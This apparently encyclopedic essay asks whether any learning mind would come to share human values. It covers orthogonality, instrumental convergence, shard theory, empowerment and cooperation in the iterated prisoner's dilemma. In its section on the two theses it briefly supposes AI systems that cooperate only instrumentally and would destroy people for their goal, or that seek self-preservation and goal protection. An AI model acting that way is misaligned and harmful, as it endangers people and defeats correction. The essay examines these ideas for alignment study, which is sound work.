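# Would Any Learning Mind Come to Share Human Values?

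## What the question is

Value convergence is the idea that minds with different origins would come to hold some of the same values. It bears on what to expect of any nonhuman mind, such as an animal, an intelligent alien or an artificial system that learns. Some of what people care about, such as keeping promises or staying on good terms with neighbours, may be useful to almost anyone who lives among others, in which case any capable learner would pick it up. Other things, such as the taste of salt or the smell of a newborn, seem tied to human bodies and ancestry. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about which values belong in which group.

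The question is which human values we should expect a mind with no human ancestry to acquire if it learns by trial and error in a world with other agents. Researchers already run small versions of this case. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes software agents that learned in a shared simulated world and stayed near one another only when the experimenters rewarded them for it. With that added reward, they earned less reward from the world itself. The researchers guess that agents that stay close together explore less, collect fewer resources, and learn too little from one another to make up for the loss.

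The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) did come to cooperate, without special machinery for it. They trained against a wide variety of partners in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Each learned to adjust to its partner during play, which let the partner pressure it, and this mutual pressure pushed the pair towards cooperation. The two results are compatible because in each case the agents learned what earned them reward. Whether the cooperators valued cooperation depends on what "valued" means.

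### The basic terms

A value is something an agent steers towards across many situations. A woman who keeps her word to friends, strangers and people she dislikes values keeping it, while someone who keeps it once, under threat, may not. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly defines values as "systematic preferences". An agent can steer towards something without endorsing it. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites the old philosophical case of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. The addict steers towards the drug but rejects it on reflection, so anyone who claims that all minds would reach the same values needs to specify whether they mean what minds steer towards or what they endorse on reflection.

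An end, or terminal value, is something an agent values for its own sake, as most people value freedom from pain. A means, or instrumental value, is something an agent values because it helps the agent get something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which many people have good reason to do but hardly anyone has a drive to do. Something can be both an end and a means, as when a carpenter planes wood for the wages and because she loves planing.

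A learning mind is an agent, whether animal, human or artificial, that changes its behaviour through experience. A rat that gets faster at running a maze is a learning mind, but a thermostat isn't, because experience doesn't change how it responds. Reward, the internal signal that strengthens the thoughts or actions that came before it, often drives the change. When a child bites into a ripe fig, the sweetness acts as reward, and the child reaches for figs more readily afterwards.

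An innate drive is a built-in circuit that produces reward or punishment. Hunger makes eating rewarding, for example, and pain makes touching a hot stove punishing. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, places these drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose logic the genome specifies, and distinguishes those regions from others, such as the cortex, that learn within a lifetime. Innate drives differ between species. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in *Asterisk* magazine, lists food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding among the human drives, and notes that humans are innately disposed to pay special attention to faces and voices. An artificial learner inherits none of this, and its designers choose what it finds rewarding.

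Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, distinguishes reward from value. A situation has high value if the learner can reliably get from it to reward, even if the situation itself yields none. Sotala suggests that human values develop in this way, as concepts that group situations that have led to reward before, and that people then value those situations for their own sake. On this account, ordinary learning turns means into ends. Sotala presents this definition as preliminary, and it leaves open how firmly people hold the new end once the reward stops.

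### Three things "the same values" can mean

Minds with different origins converge when they arrive at the same result, and they may do so in three ways. They may find the same means useful (convergence of means). They may come to value those means as ends (convergence of ends). Or they may form the same concepts of good and bad, and sort actions under them much as people do, without being inclined to act accordingly (convergence of concepts).

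Minds can converge on honesty as a means without sharing it as an end. Suppose an artificial trader sells grain to the same customers every week. The customers talk to each other, so cheating on the weight would lose the trader more business than it gained, and the trader weighs honestly. Most traders in that market would do the same, whatever they meant to spend the profits on, but honesty need not be an end for any of them. If it isn't, the trader will cheat a customer who is leaving town for good and cannot check the scales. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, a machine whose only end is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and it would destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce more.

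The trader could change so that it gives true weight even to the departing customer, at a loss. Bostrom describes one way this could happen. An agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it has a reason to adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and to let others verify that it has done so. Honesty would then be an end in itself for the trader, but it might still lack the human concept of honesty. It could say only true things and still see no difference between a candid seller and one who says nothing false but lets the buyer go on believing that a bad roof is sound. It might also see nothing bad in another trader's lie. Such a trader would share an honest person's ends in the cases that come up in the grain trade without sharing that person's concepts.

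The confidence trickster is the reverse case. Tricksters need to understand honesty very well, including what people count as a lie, which omissions they forgive, and what makes a stranger seem trustworthy. This doesn't make them honest, and because they never stay anywhere long, they have little use for honesty even as a means to something else. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want), describes a machine in the same position. The machine cares only about making paperclips, but it can predict very accurately what humans will say and think about right and wrong.

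The claim that different minds converge on the same concepts has an easy version and a hard one. Anyone who studies chess closely will learn the concept of a gambit, because chess is full of gambits, but that is no reason to expect the concept on a planet without chess. Similarly, an alien who had spent years among people would surely form some concept of what people call fair. The harder claim is that aliens who had never met a human would form one too. If so, fairness would be a convergent abstraction, a concept that different learners form because they face similar data and pressures.

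### Why two well-known theses leave the question open

Bostrom's paper also set out two theses that frame most of the later discussion. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any purpose. Arbital supports the thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning. On the weak form of the thesis, such a mind is possible. On the strong form, it also need not be twisted, inefficient or lacking in self-knowledge, and its goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple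 mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

All of this concerns which minds are possible. Stuart Armstrong makes that explicit in *General purpose intelligence*, where he restates the thesis as the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. It does not follow that training or evolution tends to produce them. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a comparison with biology. Only a tiny fraction of all possible genomes of a given size code for an animal with working wings, but flight evolved more than once because natural selection favoured it. Someone who knew only how rare those genomes are would have wrongly predicted that flight was very unlikely to evolve.

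*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some writers on AI defend the modest claim, that such minds are possible, but then rely on a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no connection between intelligence and motives. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the modest claim and attacks a strong one. It grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, and that a mind could model human morality perfectly without adopting it, but denies that such narrow goals would survive long competition among minds that improve themselves. It predicts that minds would converge on the pursuit of intelligence itself rather than on human values.

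Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis outright for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They learn from human writing, so they absorb human preferences along with human knowledge. Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences" and contrasts them with the inherent values of organisms that must keep themselves alive. This argument covers only one kind of training, so paperclip-makers could still be possible by some other route. Heylighen also argues that if intelligence and values were separate, any mind would face more possibilities than a physical computer could evaluate. That is a serious objection to a mind that must score every outcome before it acts, but the thesis requires only a mind that pursues a strange goal about as well as people, using shortcuts, pursue ordinary ones.

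Instrumental convergence, the other thesis, is the claim that agents with very different ends will seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists survival, protecting one's final goals from change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes the idea precise. He calls a means convergent if an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it when its final goals are drawn at random, in a way that favors no outcome over another.

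Suppose, for example, that an agent must choose between two doors. The left door lets it choose later between outcomes A and B, while the right door leads only to C. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the favourite lies behind the left door with probability 2/3. Under most goals, the agent therefore does best by choosing the left door, which keeps more options open. If instead the left door leads to A or B and the right door to C or D, the probability falls to 1/2, so we can't predict which door the agent will choose. Tarsney proves more generally that neither power nor any other convergent means can rank all the options an agent might face.

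Bostrom's list does not include honesty, friendship or respect for group norms. They might belong on it for agents that live among others of similar strength, and Bostrom concedes that the possible presence of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways not yet fully understood. Even then, the thesis would show only that agents converge on the same means, not that a learner comes to care about its friends for their own sake. Also, treating an agent's goals as a random draw models ignorance about them, whereas evolution and training heavily favour some goals over others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behaviour which causes training to select those same motivations.

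So the question is about conditional probabilities. A commenter on the forum post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* writes it almost as a formula:

P(set of values | environment and development)

The commenter suggests that cooperation would be the convergent value in a world that consisted only of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Results from richer worlds are mixed. The learners in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) developed reputation norms that supported cooperation, without preset rules or extra reward. But in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), which used a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, an agent that learned from the task reward alone coordinated poorly and did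 worse than one whose reward also favoured predictable behaviour and attention to who had the advantage.

### How widely a value is shared

People sometimes call a value "human" without asking whether other species share it. A few values may be specifically human, plausibly including the wish to leave a good name after death, but other animals certainly care for their offspring too. The Montreal Review's *What neuroscience tells us about morality* traces this care, in mammals, to a modification of the circuitry by which an animal looks after itself. That circuitry came to cover offspring, mates and kin as well, and in some species, including humans, it extends more weakly to friends and even strangers.

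Other values may be common to social animals whatever their ancestry. Bostrom guesses that an intelligent alien from a social species might show loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and perhaps some concern for its reputation. An alien from a solitary species would have less reason to, but it would probably still have motives to do with food, temperature and injury, because it evolved. Bostrom adds that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. The broadest claim covers any agent, evolved or built, that lives among other agents. The value usually proposed for all such agents is keeping agreements with partners who can retaliate.

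Evidence for a narrow claim may not support a wider one. Rats and people both nurse their young, but they inherited the habit from a common ancestor, so the similarity is not evidence about what a learner without mammalian ancestors would do. A habit found in people, ants and software would be much better evidence, provided nobody had deliberately built it into the software.

### Five views

Five views give different answers, and they do not all concern the same kind of convergence. The first is that learning to meet needs is enough. On this view, which may be called the four-step account, a brain learns to value first coordination, then following its wants, then relationships, and finally group norms. The second view draws on game theory and holds that agents of any kind settle on cooperation and norms when they have to deal with one another repeatedly. Third, some philosophers expect minds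 that examine their values carefully, in the light of arguments and facts, to revise them towards the same result. Fourth, defenders of contingency hold that human values are accidents of human history and could have been otherwise. Fifth, Byrnes defends the view that compassion, friendship and the sense of justice grow out of specific inborn social drives, so a mind without those drives would not acquire them by learning alone.

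## The view that learning to meet needs leads any mind to social values

The four-step account comes from a few sentences on a web forum. In a thread titled *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, someone asked how human values emerge from the brain. One answer, apparently by Gunnar Zarncke, listed four things that a brain learns in turn. Each helps the brain keep its body healthy, and each comes to feel good. This can all happen without the person noticing. The answer cites no experiments, but it briefly states an idea that several longer theories share.

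### The four steps

A brain first learns to coordinate its senses and movements. An infant swipes at a rattle, misses, and some weeks later manages to grasp it. She has learned which movements bring about which sensations, which helps because a body that can aim, grasp and dodge gets more food and fewer injuries. According to the account, noticing a pattern or making a successful movement feels good. This step assumes that the learner has needs. Better coordination clearly benefits an animal that can starve, but it is much less clear what would benefit a program that runs equally well whatever it does. The step also assumes that small successes feel rewarding long before they bring food, since grasping a rattle doesn't feed the infant.

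The brain next learns to follow its wants. It forms a general idea of its own interests and desires, and finds that the body gets the nutrients and rest it needs when it acts on them. A toddler who eats when hungry and lies down when tired does better than one who ignores both. This account depends on the assumption that wants match needs. In animals they mostly do, and Sotala explains why with the idea of an optimal reward function. An animal can't observe how many descendants it will leave, so it can't learn from that number. It learns from a reward function, a rule that determines which events are rewarding. Evolution favours the rules whose owners leave the most descendants, averaged over the environments they are likely to meet. Primates find sweetness rewarding because sweet things used to be ripe fruit, but a primate that can get sweets may ruin its teeth by following its wants. An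 artificial learner's designers can also choose a reward unrelated to its upkeep, and the learner could then wreck itself by following its wants.

In the third step, the brain learns that it can satisfy its wants more easily by cultivating particular relationships. Two foragers who share what they find will eat on more days than either would alone. A good relationship comes to feel good, and the thought of losing it hurts. This assumes a lot about the learner's surroundings. The learner must live among others who have something to offer, be able to tell them apart and meet them again, and be treated better by them when it treats them well. It must also be unable to get the same things more easily by force or by its own efforts. Leopards learn throughout their lives but live mostly alone, so learning does not always lead to a social life.

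The neuroscientist Shir Atzil gives a more detailed version of this step for human infants in Pereyra's interview *We are designed to exist together* (2026). She starts from allostasis, which means regulating the body by anticipating its needs. Eating when hungry is homeostasis, while packing a sandwich beforehand is allostasis. A newborn can do neither, so it cries, and somebody feeds, warms or soothes it. After many repetitions, the infant's brain learns that its life depends on this person. Atzil thinks this is how people come to love, and says that "bonding is learned, not pre-programmed". The infant can bond with any adult who reliably meets its needs, related or not, as one would expect if the bond comes from the care. Fostering experiments with rats also show how much early care matters, since female pups born to inattentive mothers but raised by attentive ones become attentive mothers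 themselves.

None of this shows that the infant starts with nothing social. It is born with a cry that brings adults, who have their own motives for responding. Atzil's mechanism also depends on helplessness, because a mind that could meet its own needs from the first day would have no occasion to learn that its life depends on someone else.

In the last step, the brain learns that members of a group expect much the same things of everyone, and that relationships go more smoothly for people who meet those expectations and present a stable, predictable identity. A new employee who learns not to interrupt in meetings, and who behaves consistently from day to day, will have fewer quarrels. Following norms and having stable values then come to feel rewarding. For this to work, the group must have shared expectations, its members must remember who broke them, and learners must gain more than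 they lose by complying.

*Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity*, a brain-imaging study, draws on theoretical work that gives a bodily reason for conforming. People who learn what others expect live in a more predictable social world, and a brain that predicts well uses less energy. This reason applies to any norm. A feuding clan's rule of revenge makes its members predictable to one another, and so does a village's rule of hospitality. The fourth step therefore leads a learner to follow norms but doesn't determine which ones.

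According to the forum answer, values may keep developing after the fourth step. It describes a further stage, taken from Robert Kegan's theory of adult development, in which people deal with tensions between groups by becoming more fluid. The identity that became stable in the fourth step then becomes less stable again.

### How many minds the account covers

Zarncke seems to have posted the account again in another discussion, where someone, apparently Alexey Turchin, replied that it described a convergent value system of any mind and had nothing specifically human in it. Zarncke agreed. He said the human part comes from the body's needs, such as food, temperature and reproduction, and from the environment, including how many other people there are and where the resources are. He allowed that language and culture help people learn by naming things and making some behaviours more noticeable.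 But he thought people would pick up the principles even without an existing society, and said that this does happen in some randomly assembled societies.

The account's own steps don't support a claim about "any mind", because they work only for a learner that has needs, wants roughly what it needs, can't easily meet those needs alone, and lives among others who can help, remember and respond. A chess program wouldn't qualify, however well it learned. Many possible minds still would, including some very strange ones. An alien that breathed methane and lived on sunlight might qualify if sunlit ground were scarce and it took several aliens to hold a patch of it.

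The steps most directly support convergence of means, since at each one the learner finds something that helps it get what it already wanted. The further claim that each new thing comes to feel rewarding requires a mechanism that makes useful things enjoyable. Without one, a learner could calculate that friends were useful and have no need to enjoy their company.

### How a friend acquires value

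Reinforcement learning supplies one. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the reward that a person, place or situation leads to. After each encounter it compares the estimate with what happened and corrects part of the error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward received and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. Suppose a child meets a new friend for whom she feels nothing yet, so V = 0. Every meeting ends with food, which counts as a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the first meeting V is 0.1. At the second, the food exceeds her expectation by only 0.9, so V rises by 0.09, to 0.19. Each meeting closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after n meetings

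V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

After ten meetings the friend's learned value is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

Value also passes back to whatever predicts the friend. Suppose the child always walks down a certain lane to the friend's house. The lane has no food in it, but it leads to the friend, so at each visit she moves the lane's value a tenth of the way towards the friend's current value. (Assume that she doesn't mind waiting.) The first walk changes nothing, because the friend isn't worth anything to her yet. The second raises the lane's value to 0.01. After ten visits it is about 0.26, and after fifty it is about 0.97, when the friend's value is 0.99. The later steps of the four-step account could work in the same way, with the child coming to value the friend because the friend provides food, and then good manners because they keep the friendship going.

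Nothing in the rule favours people. A vending machine that gave the child food at every visit would also be worth 0.65 to her after ten visits. On this account, if friends come to matter more than machines, it's because a friend also predicts many other things, such as warmth, protection, help with a heavy load and information about where to find berries. V is only a forecast of reward, which leaves open whether the child's attachment would fade if the food stopped.

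A finding about rats in Sotala's paper shows that the simple rule is also incomplete. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste. When researchers deprived them of salt, they began to want it before they had ever tasted it while deprived. Under the rule above, they should have kept avoiding it, because all their experience had taught them that the taste was nasty. Their brains must have recomputed the value of salt from the state of their bodies. This is good evidence that wants track needs, as the second step requires, but it also suggests that some of what the account attributes to learning comes from inherited physiology.

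### Concepts that carry value

To value friendship and not just one friend, a child needs a concept that covers many people and occasions. Sotala's definition of human values, as concepts that abstract over rewarding situations, helps the four-step account here. He argues that a successful organism should group situations by what they lead to, even where they look different. His evidence comes from a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. In Space Invaders, the program's internal representation put some screens close together that looked different but were likely to lead to similar scores, and kept apart some that looked alike but were likely to lead to different ones. Similarly, a learner who profits in similar ways from a shared meal, a borrowed axe and a night's shelter might bring them under one concept, even though they look different.

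Sotala also suggests that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to most concepts may be part of how the brain records what a thing is worth. These feelings spread from one thing to another, much as value spread from the friend to the lane. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any gathering where somebody might suggest the zoo, and later about whatever might lead to such a gathering. Sotala is cautious here because wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, and he focuses on liking mostly because of an intuition that it is closer to what people truly care about.

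The definition explains how a person could learn to value friendship, but it gives less support to the claim that any mind would. How a learner groups situations depends on what it finds rewarding, so two learners with different reward functions could live in the same village and group its events differently. Both would learn to value friendship only if nearly everything either found rewarding came through their neighbours. That may be true in a small farming village in a hard climate, but it is less plausible for a machine that is rewarded for getting electricity and has its own solar panels.

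### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, have a related theory in which values are less unified. In their shard theory, each value is a "shard", which particular contexts activate and which then influences decisions. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre. Through credit assignment, the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily the next time the friend is nearby. After enough repetitions, the person has a "friendship-shard", which makes them more inclined to seek the friend's company when the friend is around.

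On this theory, a person can be generous at home and ruthless at work without contradiction, because different surroundings activate different shards. A value has to hold across many situations, so a shard that activates only around one friend in one café is closer to a habit than a value.

Shard theory agrees with the four-step account that people build social values out of reinforcement. But the example begins with a smile that is already rewarding. The person may have learned as a baby that smiles come before milk and warmth, in which case the smile gained its value in the same way as the friend with the food. Or smiles may please people from the start, in which case a social reward existed before the learning began. It isn't clear from CHAI's summary which is true.

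Pope also expects much less uniformity than the four-step account implies. In the thread where that account appeared, he describes values as context-dependent strategies for getting reward, and argues that people with identical reward circuitry would still end up with very different values, because different strategies happened to work for them. Early experience matters most, since the values a person already has affect which new ones they adopt. Pope imagines someone who learned as a child not to steal and later meets utilitarianism, which could approve of robbing a bank if the money made enough people happy. She might reject it outright, use it only for questions such as where to give to charity, or adopt a version that includes a rule against theft. Someone who had met the two ideas in the opposite order might have ended up with different values.

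If Pope is right, learning from reward makes minds alike only where the same strategies bring rewards in almost every environment. Keeping promises to people one will meet again may well bring rewards almost everywhere. It's much less likely that any one attitude to inheritance, or to eating pigs, does.

### Empowerment and curiosity as general drives

The four-step account doesn't explain why the infant finds her first reward in catching hold of the rattle, before grasping things has got her anything. Jacob Cannell offers an answer in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that much human motivation comes from one general drive to have many options, and that nearly any capable learner would need a similar drive.

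The measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, who defined empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In the version that uses future states of the world, an agent in situation s has empowerment

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's next few actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Where nothing happens by chance, this comes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Take an agent on a tiled floor that can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions. In the middle of the room it can reach five tiles, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, or about 1.6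 bits. An agent that wants empowerment will therefore leave the corner. Cannell reports that artificial agents driven by approximations of this measure do move to the centres of rooms, and that they also use keys, escape predators and learn to walk. Nobody has to reward them separately for each skill.

The drive becomes social because much of what a child can bring about happens through other people. Cannell argues that a general learning signal of this kind can't distinguish a hidden variable that represents a limb's position from one that represents a parent's belief. Both affect what happens next, and the child learns to control both. She would then learn to win her parents over in much the same way as she learned to use her hands. Cannell derives fun and the human interest in status, knowledge and power from the same source.

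This would account for the first two steps and part of the third, but it yields influence over others rather than concern for them. A popular host and a feared tyrant both have many options that depend on other people, and the tyrant needn't care about any of those people. Cannell acknowledges this gap and makes an exception for sexual attraction, along with the empathy, love and altruism that align people with their families and allies. This is a large exception for the question of shared values, since it includes most of what people mean when they say they value a friend.

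The argument also relies on curiosity. A newborn has to explore before it can predict what its actions will do, and it needs those predictions to tell which situations leave its options open. Cannell therefore treats curiosity as a subgoal of empowerment. The two can conflict, because curiosity leads an agent to seek surprises that it would remove if it were trying to gain control. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026), from Sensorimotor AI, reports a similar tension. The researcher David Abel proved that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly the extent to which its observations shape its actions. Every learner has to balance the two, and minds that balanced them differently might differ in how readily they adopted a group's norms.

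In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes doubts that a baby could follow such a drive, because infants, like many adults, can't realistically work out which actions will leave them with more options later. A vengeful man may benefit because people learn not to cross him, but he doesn't seek revenge to protect his reputation. Byrnes thinks that people have a collection of specific innate drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate a drive for empowerment, and that they learn the rest, such as a liking for money, by finding out what it gets them. He counts the desire for status among the innate drives. Cannell replies that children learn to want status very early, and that neuroscience and experiments with artificial networks show that infants do learn from signals broadly like empowerment.

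Byrnes also pointed out that flapping is at first as useless to a newborn bat as to a newborn human, yet only the bat flaps, which suggests that the bat has an inborn urge to do so. Cannell answered that a general drive to keep options open would produce flapping in a bat's body and flailing in a human baby's. That may well be right, but if one drive produces such different behaviour in different bodies, two minds could share the drive and still have little else in common.

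### What "feels rewarding" leaves open

The four-step account leaves the same uncertainty about why adhering to group norms feels rewarding. The feeling could be a learned prediction, in which case fitting in has led to company, help and food so often that it now feels good in advance, as the lane did to the child. Or it could come from a drive, in which case people have an innate circuit that makes fitting in pleasant or standing out unpleasant, and learn only what the local norms are. A mind with no human ancestry could acquire the learned prediction in the right surroundings, but it would need some other source for the circuit.

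*To Conform or Not to Conform* describes an experiment whose results could be explained by a drive to conform or by a learned dislike of disagreement. People played a gambling game in which they chose before seeing what the others had chosen. Their chance of winning was even whatever they did, so the group's choices gave them no useful information, and agreeing could win them little approval, but they still conformed. When their choices differed from the group's, recordings of their brain activity showed a larger feedback-related negativity, a signal that researchers associate with bad outcomes. The researchers concluded that being independent is stressful and aversive. But the participants had already lived among other people for years, and disagreement had presumably often had bad consequences for them. A dislike learned in those years would show up in the game too, even though disagreement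 had no such consequences there.

The imaging study of conformity and hierarchy has the same problem. When participants had a higher-ranking partner, the researchers found no extra brain activity when participants learned whether their response would be public or private. The researchers suggest that the brain had probably already worked out the value of conforming to a superior. That value could have come from experience or from the genes.

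Social values could also come from a mix of innate drives and learning. *Loneliness and social conformity* likens adjusting to norms to reinforcement learning, but it starts from an innate drive for connection, which makes loneliness painful. People would then learn norms as a means to connection, and the reward that taught them would itself be social. The third step of the account would start from a need for company instead of a need for food, and a learner that didn't need company might never take that step.

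A drive aimed directly at norms would be hard for evolution to build. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the cortex builds its concepts from scratch and stores them without labels, so the genome can't simply specify which pattern of activity stands for a norm. An inborn drive would have to respond to something easier to detect, perhaps a frown or a raised voice. Researchers can't ethically test whether people have such a drive, because they would need to raise a child for whom fitting in had never led to food, comfort or company, and see whether the child enjoyed fitting in anyway.

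## The view that cooperation and norms are what any group of agents will settle on

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain cooperation without mentioning drives, brains or bodies, so it may matter little whether people are born wanting to fit in. On this view, dealing with other agents raises certain problems, such as how to trade with someone who could cheat, and any capable agents would find much the same solutions, whatever they were made of. The forum essay *Alien Axiology* makes the boldest version of this claim, which is broader than the one the mathematics supports. It argues that all intelligent life tends towards the same cooperative values, much as many unrelated animals have evolved eyes.

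### When cooperation pays

Suppose two traders swap closed sacks, salt for grain, and each could fill a sack with sand instead. If both are honest, each ends up with goods worth 3. If both cheat, each keeps only their own goods, worth 1. If only one cheats, the cheat ends up with both salt and grain, worth 5, and the honest trader gets nothing. Each trader therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. If both reason this way, each gets 1 instead of 3.

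Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the honest move cooperation and the dishonest one defection. They write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S.

The calculation changes if the traders expect to meet again. Let δ be the weight a trader gives to the next swap relative to this one. It may be less than 1 because the trader is impatient, or because there may not be a next swap. Suppose also that the partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth

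R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

while defecting now brings T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the two traders, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. If δ is only the chance of another swap, a relationship at that threshold lasts two swaps on average, so cooperation doesn't require a long future.

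A milder threat requires a larger δ. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous round. A trader who cheats such a partner every other round earns 5 and 0 alternately, which with these payoffs beats steady honesty whenever δ is below 2/3. Cooperation also requires that the traders not know which swap will be their last. García and van Veelen (2018) give the standard argument in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

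The condition depends only on the payoffs and how much the agents value future payoffs, so it applies to software and aliens as well as people. But it assumes that each side notices when the other defects, recognises the other at the next meeting, and loses something when the other stops cooperating. An agent powerful enough to do as well under mutual defection as under mutual cooperation has no such reason to cooperate.

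### Axelrod's tournaments

The condition shows that cooperation can be worthwhile against one particular strategy, but an agent rarely knows what strategy its partner is using. The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for strategies that do well against many others. For his first tournament, he invited 14 experts to submit computer programs. Each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. A program scored 5, 3, 1 or 0 points in each round, and the one with the most points overall won.

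Tit for tat won, although it was the simplest entry. It averaged 504 points a match, where mutual cooperation throughout would have earned 600 and mutual defection 200. Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, in which the match lengths were not known in advance. Tit for tat won again. This surprised people, partly because tit for tat can never outscore its partner. It won by doing fairly well with many partners. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again, and its behavior is easy to recognize.

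Later work has confirmed the result and shown how much it depended on the other entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a similar program that could also break out of a run of mutual retaliation won another 31%. The programs cooperated on 75% of moves on average. The researchers think this is unsurprising, since many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to resemble tit for tat or cooperate with it.

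Tit for tat does worse when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they go on taking turns punishing each other. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of coming out as its opposite, tit for tat lost its lead and the average cooperation rate fell to 65%. They also ran a tournament with 272 programs and no mistakes. Training, rather than a human designer, had produced eleven of the top sixteen. The leading programs cooperated with one another but seem to have exploited weaker ones. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit for tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 programs.

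The tournament's format also affects which strategy wins. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) uses the scores from the first tournament to work out which program would have won if the fifteen had first competed in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat won only 11% of the time, but one of the eight programs that never defected first won 99.7% of the time. The advice never to defect first has therefore lasted better than tit for tat itself, though it too has limits. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compares 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and finds no single best one. Never defecting first helped when matches were long or free of mistakes. Contrary to Axelrod's advice, it also helped to be slightly envious of the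 partner's score, and the most successful strategies cooperated about as often as the field as a whole.

These tournaments are better evidence about what succeeds against the programs people tend to write than about minds in general, because an alien's best strategy would depend on what the other aliens were doing.

### Whether agents find cooperation and keep it

A learner may also fail to find a cooperative arrangement that would benefit it. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of learners who could each give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 2, over many rounds. Each learner made small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. These pairs got stuck because a player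 who occasionally cooperates with a partner who always defects gets nothing in return and lowers its own payoff.

In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero simulated players that learned which whole strategy to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, these players most often arrived at grim trigger. They probably did better than McAvoy's learners because adopting grim trigger in one step gave them the threat and the cooperation together, while McAvoy's learners had to build up both a little at a time.

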